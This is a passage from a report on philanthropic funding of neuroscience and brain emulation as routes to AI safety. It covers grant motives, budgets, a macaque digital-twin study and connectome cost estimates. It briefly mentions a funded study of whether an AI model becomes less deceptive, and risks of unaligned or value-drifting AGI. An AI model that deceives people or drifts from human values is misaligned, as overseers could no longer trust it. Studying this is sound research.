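Lad and colleagues studied two areas of the macaque's visual system, the primary visual cortex (V1) and V4. V1 neurons mostly respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and simple formulas describe them well. No such formula exists for V4 neurons, which respond to mixtures of shape, colour and texture. The group had recorded neurons in both areas while monkeys looked at natural images, and trained digital twins on the results. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 438 in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%).

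For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and picked the 15 that it predicted would excite the neuron most and the 15 that would excite it least. Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each selected photograph, compared the two sets of captions, and wrote a short hypothesis about what the neuron preferred. The researchers asked for concrete descriptions, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of just an eye.

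They tested each hypothesis by having an image generator draw new pictures from it and feeding them to the twin. Pictures designed to excite a neuron drove 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and V1 results were similar. Random photographs did the same for only about 10% of neurons. Pictures designed to suppress a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons. The researchers suspect that language may be too coarse to describe the exact angles and spacings that V1 neurons respond to.

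These success rates come with a large qualification, because Lad and colleagues used the twin both to choose the photographs and to score the new pictures, which no monkey saw. They also note that their captioning model, image generator and twin for V4 were all trained on similar collections of images, so the models' outputs might be consistent with one another without describing the neuron correctly. The comparison with random photographs rules out the simplest version of this problem, because the same twin scored those too. It can't show that the descriptions hold for other kinds of image or in a living brain.

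The study does more for neuroscience than for AI safety. It adapts an interpretability technique in which a language model describes what the units inside another AI model respond to. The V4 twin is also based on AI engineering, since its core is an image classifier that other researchers had made robust through adversarial training. Using a robust machine to help model a brain reverses the hope expressed in the roadmap, that brains would help engineers build robust machines. Lad and colleagues present their method as a step towards AI agents that explore the brain by running cheap experiments on digital twins. If such agents eventually discover how animals see so reliably, AI safety could benefit, but this would take several further steps.

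### When the safety reason appeared

In its launch notice, Amaranth said that Enigma would "decode the brain" and did not mention AI safety. The launch probably came before the roadmap, because the notice is below the roadmap in a list that appears to run from newest to oldest. By November 2024, the safety case for digital twins, Enigma's speciality, was public in the roadmap, which Tolias and Sanborn co-wrote with others.

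This order suggests that the public argument about AI safety came after the grant, but the evidence is weak because a one-line notice leaves out most of a donor's reasons. Fickel could have had AI safety in mind from the start. The subject was at least close to Tolias's scientific interests. He told Stanford Medicine that "in many ways, the seed of intelligence is the ability to generalize robustly," which is similar to the roadmap's idea of robustness.

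Descriptions of the project elsewhere emphasise benefits other than safety. In the interview about the computing cluster, the team said the project was meant to give neuroscientists a tool and to provide designs for more efficient computer vision. Stanford adds treatments for neurological disorders, brain-computer interfaces, and AI that learns more like a brain. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Tolias* describes his goal as advancing computing and finding therapies for brain disorders. Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* comes closest to a safety aim, saying that he hopes to design AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable". An interpretable system would be easier to check, but the other two qualities concern capability.

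Tolias and Sanborn were also making the safety case for research that could benefit their own project. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it makes their authorship weak evidence of why the donor paid. The involvement of three Amaranth staff members in the roadmap is better evidence. Overall, the evidence supports treating Enigma as a grant with mixed motives and including it in the broad count but not the strict one.

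### Metamorphic

Some people from Enigma have since helped found Metamorphic, a company in Palo Alto that trains large models on neural data. In *General Application*, a 2026 advertisement, Metamorphic says its founders worked on Enigma, MICrONS and the Neuropixels silicon probes. It expects the next advances in AI to come from "a change in form, beyond scale", meaning systems that borrow more from brains and depend less on size.

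Metamorphic's recruitment material promises AI that is efficient, flexible and robust, but does not repeat the safety argument. Metamorphic's *Research Scientist [Computer Vision]* comes closest, with its call for people who have "ambitious goals for AI progress" and want "the best possible long-term outcomes", but almost any AI company could say the same. The company has also advertised for engineers in robotics and reinforcement learning, which suggests that it wants to build both models that explain the brain and machines that act. Its founders evidently don't expect safety to attract applicants, but they may still care about it, since job advertisements don't show everything a company believes.

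A gift can therefore help advance AI capabilities, even if the donor hoped for the opposite. Forest Neurotech's path to Merge Labs was similar. Enigma is especially exposed to this risk because it studies the cortex rather than the older circuits central to Steven Byrnes's programme. A funder worried about this could require grantees to publish their safety results, or could choose projects with less commercial value. A publishing requirement would not stop the company from using what its staff had learned.

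### The 2025 request for information

In 2025 Amaranth published a request for information on what neuroscience could do if AGI came within about three years. Funders use such requests to collect ideas before deciding what to fund, so this one does not add to either count.

The question posed a problem for the foundation's own roadmap, which had allowed seven years. At the growth rates Mineault and colleagues gave, the number of neurons researchers can record at once would increase over three years by a factor of about 1.5 with electrodes and 3.7 with imaging. Three years also leaves little time to develop a new device, collect data with it, train a model and apply the results to AI. A funder who took the date seriously would probably favour projects that reuse existing recordings. The macaque study, for example, combined existing recordings with commercial AI models, although its subject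 was neuroscience and not safety.

Granted AI's copy of Amaranth's news lists no award made in response to the request. The two items above the roadmap fit a longer timetable. They are a milestone for E11 Bio's brain mapping and Silver Linings, a simulation that estimates how breakthroughs in ageing research would affect the US population and economic growth.

### Sorting the grants

The table sorts Amaranth's known projects by the reasons the foundation has publicly given for funding them. "Mixed" means that Amaranth cited AI safety alongside other reasons, including reasons it gave only after making the grant.

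| Project | What the money supports | Sum made public | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | The roadmap, written partly by Amaranth's staff | None | Safety |
| Enigma Project | Recordings and models of the visual cortex | None | Mixed |
| E11 Bio | Cheaper brain mapping | None | Mixed |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound imaging of the brain | $18 million from four donors | Mixed at most |
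| Boyden's laboratory at MIT | Imaging up to five kinds of molecule in a cell at once | None | Unrelated |
| Xin Jin's laboratory at Scripps | The effects of genes on the developing cortex | None | Unrelated |
| Impetus Grants | Fast grants for the biology of ageing | Up to $500,000 per grant | Unrelated |
| Time Initiative | Fellowships for young researchers on ageing | None | Unrelated |

The gift to Forest Neurotech is the most doubtful example of funding for AI safety. The roadmap recommends Forest's method, functional ultrasound, but the gift came before the roadmap, and nothing in its announcement concerned AI. It would not count under a definition that requires a safety reason at the time of the gift.

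Amaranth's advisers also have close ties to several recipients. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, sits on Amaranth's board and runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio and announced Forest's funding. Martin Borch Jensen advises the foundation and is president of the non-profit behind Impetus Grants. Such overlaps are common in small fields, where the people who know enough to judge a proposal often run similar projects, but they give advisers an incentive to see their own projects as fitting the foundation's aims.

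Because so few grant amounts are available, any estimate of the safety-motivated share has to start from an assumption. The simplest is that Amaranth divided its grants equally among the four areas on its homepage, so that neuroAI and neurotechnology each received a quarter.

The low estimate for the strict count is close to zero, because the roadmap is the only project whose main purpose is clearly AI safety. The high estimate is a little under $25 million, a quarter of the later total of nearly $100 million, and assumes that safety was the main reason for every neuroAI grant. The true figure is probably near the low estimate, given how Amaranth and Stanford describe Enigma.

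On the broad count, the low estimate is about $12.5 million, which includes only neuroAI and uses the earlier total. The high estimate is nearly $50 million, which adds all the neurotechnology and uses the later total. The safety-motivated share of Amaranth's grants is therefore between zero and 25% on the strict count and between 25% and 50% on the broad count.

An equal split may overstate the share for AI safety because it leaves out general research on ageing, such as the Impetus Grants. It could also understate that share, because recording from hundreds of mice costs far more than a fellowship and a few large projects could have taken most of the money. If Enigma alone received more than $25 million, it would exceed the quarter assumed for neuroAI. Over the years since Fickel founded Amaranth, the range for the broad count averages roughly $3 million to $10 million a year.

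## Small grants from AI safety funds

AI safety funds generally draw on several donors, make smaller grants and state their purpose more plainly than the Amaranth Foundation, which depends on one donor and rarely publishes the size of its grants. Among these funds, the Foresight Institute names brain research most explicitly. It is a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that has promoted nanotechnology and other early-stage science since 1986.

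### Foresight's budget

When the Foresight Institute began making AI safety grants in August 2023, it planned to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year across neurotechnology and brain emulation, computer security, and research on how several AI systems might cooperate or collude. It later reported that its first ten projects had received a total of $440,000, an average of $44,000 each. It had wanted to support 12 more, which had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million, and it thought the ten funded projects could have used $2.4 million. These figures cover all three areas, and Foresight gave them while asking for donations, so it had a reason to emphasise unmet demand.

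The neurotechnology area included brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a computer, and lo-fi emulation. A lo-fi emulation is a model trained to imitate a person's or animal's brain activity and behaviour, which is cheaper than copying every connection. One of Foresight's examples was a model trained on video of an animal's whole life, with no brain data, so a neurotechnology grant could go to a project that isn't brain research in the usual sense.

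Foresight Institute's budget grew to between $1.5 million and $2 million over four areas in late 2024, and to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure covered all four areas, according to the institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The institute also printed that figure in a separate call for neurotechnology proposals without saying that it covered all four, so a reader could easily mistake it for the neurotechnology budget and overstate that budget about fourfold.

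In 2025 Foresight named the area "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". It declined to fund general alignment research, because many other funders already did, and concentrated on strengthening people's abilities. It also wants people, or emulations of them, to keep up with machines. This is a different route to safety from most of Amaranth's roadmap, which is meant to give machines some of the brain's safer qualities. Foresight's grants still meet the counting rule, because it says the whole programme exists to reduce existential risks from AI (threats to humanity's survival).

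In early 2026 the Foresight Institute opened offices in San Francisco and Berlin where grantees can work and use shared computers. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered about $3 million a year across seven areas, which now included longevity and nanotechnology. Most grants were to be between $10,000 and $100,000, whereas earlier ones had sometimes exceeded $300,000. Foresight gave priority to projects that use AI as their main tool and to applicants who would work in its offices. These priorities favour neuroscientists who work mainly with computers, because a laboratory that keeps mice or large microscopes cannot easily move into an office.

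Foresight exempted longevity and nanotechnology from its AI safety criteria that year, but not neurotechnology. It said it cared about the field specifically for its potential to "improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances". Brain research grants made under those terms therefore belong in the strict count.

In autumn 2026, Foresight Institute changed its stated reasons for funding whole brain emulation. In a call that closed on 31 October, it said the benefits for medicine, longevity, space exploration and other fields were enough to justify enthusiasm. It added that progress towards AGI had made the work more urgent, since an emulation might be a safer alternative to misaligned AI. Brain research funded under this call belongs only in the broad count. Foresight expects to review applications for about three months, so the first awards are likely in early 2027.

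Foresight Institute tells donors it has awarded $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023, which is hard to reconcile with these smaller early budgets. The higher range may describe later years or include grants from outside the original programme. The figures Foresight gave at the time are better evidence for the early period.

### Who supplied the money

At first the programme relied on a donation of about $1 million a year from a donor Foresight did not name. For 2026 Foresight lists unnamed private funders, the company Protocol Labs, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, without saying how much each gave. Company money is not counted as philanthropy in this report, so part of the 2026 budget may fall outside both counts.

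Other gifts to Foresight are unrelated to neuroscience. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a grant of $485,000 for Existential Hope, a programme that promotes hopeful visions of the future. The total Foresight receives is therefore a poor estimate of what it spends on neuroscience.

### What the grants paid for

Foresight publishes descriptions of many projects but not the amounts they received. It lists recipients separately from most of the descriptions, so some recipients have to be inferred.

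The clearest case is Foresight's seed funding for Ed Boyden at MIT and Konrad Kording at the University of Pennsylvania to measure every neuron in the worm *C. elegans*. Part of the claimed link to safety is that the measurements would inform whole brain emulation, which might make biological intelligence faster and safer. This grant counts as funding for AI safety, unlike Open Philanthropy's much larger gifts to Boyden's laboratory.

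Another grant funds work on silicon nanoparticles that would reduce light scattering in living brain tissue, so that microscopes could image deeper. It probably went to Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota, who is on Foresight's list of neurotechnology grantees. The project is described as a way to better understand how mammalian brains compute, with no mention of AI. It is in the strict count only because of the programme that paid for it.

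A third project would expand brain tissue and scan it with X-rays, which might be fast enough to map a human brain's connections. The applicant argued that such maps could help explain empathy, motivation and decision making, and so help engineers build AI that is more closely aligned with human interests. However, nobody has shown how to use such a map to design an AI system's motives.

Foresight Institute also funded a lo-fi project to develop a Turing test for copies of animals, based on precise models of their behaviour. The likely recipient is Catalin Mitelut of Netholabs. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The roadmap proposes a similar test for virtual animals.

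One grant paid for a report on human brain emulation that was meant to attract talent and money to the field. This was probably *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, since one of its lead authors, Maximilian Schons, is among the grantees. Foresight and Amaranth have therefore each helped produce a long document that argues for funding the research they support. A report is a reasonable use of a small budget because it costs far less than a connectome, but it produces no new data about brains.

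Some projects in the neurotechnology area are not brain research. One tested whether an AI model becomes less deceptive when it represents itself and others in similar ways. Human empathy may have partly inspired the idea, but the experiments were on AI systems. Another project reviewed whether brain-computer interfaces could help people supervise AGI within five years.

### How much went to brain research

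Foresight published eight such descriptions together. Five cover work on brains or animals: the worm, the nanoparticles, the X-ray method, the behavioural models, and a simulation of how a brain grows from a single cell. The other three cover the emulation report, the review of interfaces and the study of deception in AI. If these eight projects are typical and cost about the same, about five-eighths of the neurotechnology money went to brain research.

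Foresight does not publish a budget for each area. The table assumes that Foresight divided each year's money equally among the areas, and then applies the five-eighths. All the sums are planned budgets or estimates based on them, not recorded payments.

| Foresight budget | Planned for the year | Areas | Estimate for neurotechnology | Estimate for brain research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 million to $1.2 million | 3 | $330,000 to $400,000 | $210,000 to $250,000 |
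| Late 2024 | $1.5 million to $2 million | 4 | $375,000 to $500,000 | $230,000 to $310,000 |
| 2025 | $4.5 million to $5.5 million | 4 | $1.1 million to $1.4 million | $700,000 to $860,000 |
| 2026 | About $3 million | 7 | $430,000 | $270,000 |

If each of the four budgets covered a separate year, they would have provided about $1.4 million to $1.7 million in total for brain research. The equal split could be wrong in either direction. Laboratory work tends to cost more than a study of AI systems, so brain projects may have received more than an equal share. But Foresight warned in 2025 that it would fund only a few exceptional neurotechnology projects in the third quarter, so it may have spent less on them than planned. For 2026, one-seventh is probably too low, because Foresight said longevity and nanotechnology projects would receive smaller grants. If those two areas had received nothing,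 neurotechnology's equal share would have been $600,000.

Even by a generous estimate, Foresight's brain grants over four years would cover only about a tenth of the $17 million that a first mouse connectome would cost, as implied by the roadmap's figures. The grants can pay for prototypes, simulations and reports, but a project that succeeds will soon need a much larger funder.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

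The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of Foresight's donors. It organises giving by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures. Independent evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar. Each donor decides how much to trust each evaluator, software turns these judgements into proposed grants, and the donor can then adjust them.

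Unlike Foresight, the fund publishes a sum for almost every recipient. But nearly all its grants are for general support, so recipients can spend the money on any of their work. The three recipients that might count toward the brain research total are Foresight, the Basis Research Institute and the Flourishing Future Foundation. The table includes everything they were due to receive, which gives an upper limit on their share of that total.

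| Round | Total | Foresight | Other candidate | All candidates' share | Foresight's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.01 million | $51,000 | Basis, $296,000 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $34.33 million | $175,000 | Flourishing Future, $300,000 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2026, main round | $63.64 million | $1.113 million | None | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The true shares are probably much lower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the main panel recommended nothing for Basis, and that all the money for Basis came from the Fairness Track, a separate panel of evaluators. The fund describes that panel's concern as using AI to empower the disempowered, which has little to do with neuroscience.

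The gift to the Flourishing Future Foundation is also doubtful, partly because most of it was conditional. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $270,000 of the $300,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. The fund described the whole amount as general support and did not mention brains.

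Foresight is the only one of the three with a clear record of paying for brain research on safety grounds, but even the grants it received seem to have had another purpose. Most of that money in 2024 and 2025 came from the Freedom Track, whose evaluators look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. That goal fits Foresight's work on decentralised AI better than its work on brains. If a quarter of the 2025 grant went to neurotechnology, that would be about $44,000, or 0.13% of the round.

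In 2026 Foresight's total rose more than sixfold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $769,000 from Tallinn, a matching pledge of $293,000, and $51,000 from Moskovitz. If Foresight spent a seventh of this on neurotechnology, that would be about $159,000, or 0.25% of the main round. The estimates for Foresight already include any of this money that it passes on as grants.

The 2026 list also shows about $5.75 million going to Convergent Research, the organisation behind the brain-mapping non-profit E11 Bio. Convergent received the money on behalf of two other projects, Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies, and neither entry mentions brain research, so searching the list by the receiving charity's name can be misleading.

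A separate 2026 round on human self-enhancement could increase this funding. The organisers planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million, and the upper figure is larger than Foresight's entire annual budget. The organisers argued that raising human intelligence would help people keep pace with AI and avoid being replaced by it. Research on brain-computer interfaces would fit this aim, but research on genes or drugs might too. Some of the money could also go to investments, which neither count includes. The fund expected to announce the results by the end of November, and its grant table listed none in the middle of that month.

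### Coefficient Giving and Manifund

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, lists 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million. Manifund, a website where people publicly seek donations for projects, distributed about $6 million through 234 grants. The average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and $26,000 at Manifund.

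These totals do not show whether either organisation has funded brain research for safety reasons. A $1 million brain grant would be 0.25% of Coefficient Giving's total, which covers just two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. A grant for brain mapping might be in neither, so a complete search would also have to include its science grants, such as the 2018 gift to Boyden's laboratory, and check the reason given for each.

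Manifund's role is equally hard to measure from totals. Foresight used the site to ask for up to $3 million for its AI safety grants, and offered to let donors restrict their donations to one of its three areas. About 80% of the money would have gone to grants and 20% to running the programme. Because this was only a request, it adds nothing to either count. Until someone checks the individual grants, the contributions of Manifund and Coefficient Giving are best treated as unknown rather than zero.

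### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, was another possible source of money for small, speculative projects. By the time it closed in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the centre's grantmaking arm. The average grant was about $43,000, almost the same as for Foresight's first ten projects. EA Funds gives no total for brain research, so this fund's contribution is also unknown.

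The managers closed the fund for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. They wanted to step back, and donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explains that few other funders supported AI safety when the fund began, whereas several now run large programmes. He adds that he or his colleagues could do more useful work elsewhere, and that unusual grants, such as those to individuals and companies, had created legal and reputational risks for the centre.

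Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go to projects chosen by the old managers, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors can share the cost of a grant. The rest, about $1 million, will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. This implies that roughly $4 million was left in all.

Lightcone Commons makes it easier for a neuroscience project to reach several funders, but also makes double counting more likely. It takes applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Foresight may forward proposals to it if the applicants agree. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the amount in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The same project could therefore appear in the records of the platform, several donors and Foresight, with a different sum in each.

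The Transformative AI Fund will mainly support technical AI safety and governance, along with training and forecasting. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and allows a minority of grants for subjects such as digital sentience. It excludes biosecurity and nuclear work unless they involve AI, but it neither names nor excludes brain research. A neuroscientist could apply under technical research by showing how a project would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The fund plans to start publishing quarterly breakdowns of its grants by cause before the end of 2026.

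## Brain mapping and emulation defended as help with alignment

None of the small AI safety grants could pay to map a mouse brain, let alone a human one. People who want funders to spend much more on such projects to improve AI safety make two arguments. The emulation argument is that a faithful copy of a human mind would be a general intelligence with human values, so such copies should ideally exist before any other AGI. The wiring argument is that brain maps would reveal the circuits behind human drives, which could help engineers design the motives of AI systems even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

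### Emulating a person before building AGI

Human brains already produce general intelligence, along with values that other people can mostly live with. Supporters of emulation argue that a computer model that reproduced one brain closely enough would have both, so its makers would not need to work out how to write human values into a machine. They could run several copies to work on alignment. The copies could also do jobs that would otherwise go to AGI, which might make it easier for governments to ban AGI built from scratch. Some supporters hope to improve a copy step by step until it becomes a superintelligence that still has human values.

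Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate human brains, makes the boldest version of the claim on its web page *Upload the Human*: "A digital human is aligned by definition." The Foresight Institute is more cautious, hoping that faster progress in emulation "may reduce the risk of unaligned AGI", as Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*.

Eon's claim holds only if the copy is exact and the person copied is trustworthy. A sceptical 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives reasons to worry about small inaccuracies. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, but slight chemical changes alter how people learn and feel. Benzodiazepines impair memory, and a change to one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning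 might therefore seem normal at first but gradually become a different person. Even an exact copy would face temptations that no human has faced, such as the ability to duplicate itself. At Foresight's workshop, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that natural selection could act on emulations and cause their values to drift.

Running the copies would also be expensive. In the memo's central estimate, one emulation would need 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which would cost about $40,000 an hour to rent. An hour of human-equivalent work would cost from $40,000 at human speed to $8,000 at five times that speed, compared with about $200 for a senior employee. These figures assume much better software than anyone has now. The largest simulation so far ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real speed. The first emulations would therefore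 be a poor substitute for either people or AI systems, and a laboratory could afford only a few of them.

Timing is an even greater difficulty. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons optimistically dates the emulation of a mouse brain to the mid-2030s and a human brain to the late 2040s. His cautious forecast adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Schons led work on, that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI unless AGI is decades away or governments agree to a long pause.

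### Mapping the circuits behind human drives

The argument for mapping the brain's wiring does not depend on winning that race. Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, has made the fullest case for it. He thinks connectomes would reveal much more about the steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, than about the cortex.

A wiring diagram of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. Byrnes compares it to the weights of a trained neural network, which give only indirect evidence about the procedure that trained it. The steering part is more like a collection of separate devices, each with its own job and wiring, so a map of its connections reveals more about what each device does. If he is right, connectomics would help researchers understand motives but wouldn't help them much to build a stronger learner.

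By his estimate, the steering part has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries. Researchers usually study these groups only when they matter for a well-known disease. Hunger circuits, for example, get much more attention than circuits for loneliness or compassion because of their link to obesity. A cheap map of the whole region would show which groups are worth a laboratory's time.

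Byrnes does not expect a map to be enough, because scientists would still have to interpret it and test their ideas in living animals. They would also want to know which cells respond to neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that influence drives and can act outside synapses. He would prefer human data, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

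That last point is a problem for the most detailed proposal based on this argument, the connectomics project that Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne put to Congress through the Institute for Progress. The project would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so differences in their wiring might show which circuits produce which social behaviour. But none of these animals is a primate, so researchers would have to assume that the circuits behind human kindness have close counterparts in small mammals, or wait for a much larger map.

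The proposal is also vague about how engineers would use the results. In the fourth year, its organisers would hold a public event and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. Turning such a circuit into a reward for an AI system would be a separate research problem.

### Would brain-like AGI arrive first?

Emulating a brain requires knowing its state, including its wiring, and the rules by which neurons compute and learn. A company that wants AGI needs only some of the rules, because it has no reason to preserve anyone's memories and can fill the gaps with ordinary engineering. The main objection to emulation research is therefore that it would produce brain-like AGI before it produced an emulation, and that this AGI would probably lack the human drives that were supposed to make emulations safe.

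Byrnes accepts this objection and considers emulating a person before building AGI desirable but unrealistic. Some other AI safety researchers go further, arguing that an emulation project does harm at every stage until it fully succeeds, because people trying to make AI more powerful can use every partial success. Participants in Foresight's workshop similarly listed faster development of unaligned AGI among the risks of studying brain-like AGI.

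One reply is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, by scanning everything and simulating the result, and so learn little that others could reuse. Byrnes considers this impractical. He points out that the fastest computers cannot simulate every transistor in the 1972 arcade game Pong in real time, and a brain is vastly more complicated. Any workable emulation would have to leave out most of the biology, and deciding what to leave out requires understanding the brain.

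Schons suggests recording the activity of a small piece of brain, mapping the same piece, and training a model to predict the activity from the anatomy. Researchers could then apply the model to parts of the brain that nobody had recorded. He calls the idea speculative and estimates that testing it would cost $50 million to $100 million. The method could reduce the need for a full theory of the brain, but critics answer that each gap filled by machine learning makes the copy less human. A model trained to work well may do so in an inhuman way, which would undermine the reason for trusting it.

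Byrnes replies differently, proposing to finish the maps before anyone understands the learning rules. If complete human connectomes were already available when someone worked out those rules, emulation might soon follow brain-like AGI. With very good secrecy and some luck, the world might even have a few years with emulations and no other AGI. He also gives several reasons emulation could still take years longer. For instance, the wiring might not contain all the information that memory depends on, or a mind that had learned to control a human body might cope badly without one.

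The likely effect on AGI could also be too small to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. The estimated benefit is tiny too. It is the product of three guesses:

0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

The 0.3% is the chance that the research would save just enough time for emulations to arrive before a global pause on AI collapsed. The 1% is the chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to such a pause. The 10% is how much the emulations would then reduce the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives a reduction of three in a million. None of these inputs is based on data, and more optimistic people could easily get a figure ten times higher. But whatever the exact numbers, the argument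 for emulation depends on a pause, because without one, more capable AI systems would be available before the first emulation.

The objection is much weaker against the wiring argument. Smaller studies have already measured much of what a whole-brain map would show about a typical patch of cortex, so the map would add little for anyone trying to copy how the cortex learns. Even some critics who think emulation research does harm see connectomics as a possible exception.

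### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals. In the older method, they then stain the tissue, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In the newer one, they use expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method from Ed Boyden's laboratory.

Expansion lets researchers use cheaper microscopes and attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot distinguish. But at 24-fold expansion, a human brain would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

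Software then aligns millions of images into a single volume and traces each neuron through it. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons together. Small error rates become serious over long distances. A nerve fibre one centimetre long can cross about 330,000 slices, so an error rate of 0.001% per slice would leave about three mistakes in it.

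People correct these mistakes by hand, and this proofreading has been by far the most expensive step. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports the trust's figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

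### What a whole brain would cost

Better software could change that total completely. Schons infers from recent work at Google that one person could now proofread about 84 times as much tissue per hour as the Wellcome report assumed. Dividing the proofreading cost by 84 and leaving the imaging cost alone gives a new estimate:

Low: $7 billion ÷ 84 + $200 million ≈ $283 million

High: $21 billion ÷ 84 + $300 million = $550 million

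A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so this comes to roughly $4 to $8 per neuron, compared with about $1,000 at recent prices.

Completed brain maps do not yet show such a saving. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the proofreading at 44 person-years for 166,700 neurons, or about 32 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The earlier female fly brain took about 33 person-years for 140,000 neurons, or 28 minutes each. Both teams may have done much of this work before the best software existed, but the 84-fold gain remains a projection until someone achieves it across a whole brain.

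Other estimates are lower still. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to produce a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million once its tools are ready. The table compares the main forecasts for a mouse.

| Forecast | First mouse brain | Further brains | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2 billion to $21.3 billion | Not given | Electron microscopes and human proofreading |
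| Foresight workshop, 2024 (Rao) | $30 million to $400 million | Not given | Several possible methods |
| E11 Bio (Asimov Press) | $100 million over five years | Not given | Expansion and protein barcodes |
| Congress proposal, 2025 (Institute for Progress) | Part of $150 million over five years | About $30 million each on average | Five small mammals mapped with the same equipment |
| Schons, 2025 | $200 million to $300 million | $50 million to $75 million | Almost no human proofreading |

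The cost estimates differ mostly because of equipment and proofreading. Schons puts the initial equipment at $150 million to $250 million, which makes the first brain much more expensive than the next. Using his own budget model, he estimates that the five-brain proposal would cost $300 million to $500 million, two to three times what Marblestone and Payne asked for, though he says optimistic settings could halve his figure. The lower estimates come from people who hope to do the work, so a funder would be wise to plan for a cost closer to Schons's estimate.

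A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Mapping them would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, a typical recent price for mapping small animals' brains. At 10 cents per neuron, it would cost $8.6 billion, comparable to the cost of the Human Genome Project. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning alone would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or $4 billion with an expansion method that combined the best available parts, which nobody has yet done. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 such microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

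A connectome is only part of an emulation. Schons guesses that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, and says the true cost could easily be ten times higher. Participants in Foresight's 2024 workshop estimated that the whole project, including a working model, would cost $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years. That looks much too low, since scanning alone could use up that budget.

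### E11 Bio

E11 Bio hopes to avoid most proofreading by giving each neuron a barcode. Its scientists genetically engineer neurons to make random combinations of 20 proteins. They expand the tissue and add fluorescent antibodies in several rounds to see which proteins each piece of neuron contains. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the software failed to trace the thin branch between them.

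If each protein is either present or absent, 20 proteins allow 2²⁰ barcodes, or about a million. A mouse brain has 70 times as many neurons, so many cells would share a barcode. The method can still work, because the barcodes mainly have to distinguish neurons whose branches run close together. Barcodes also allow lower-resolution images, which reduces the cost of imaging and storage.

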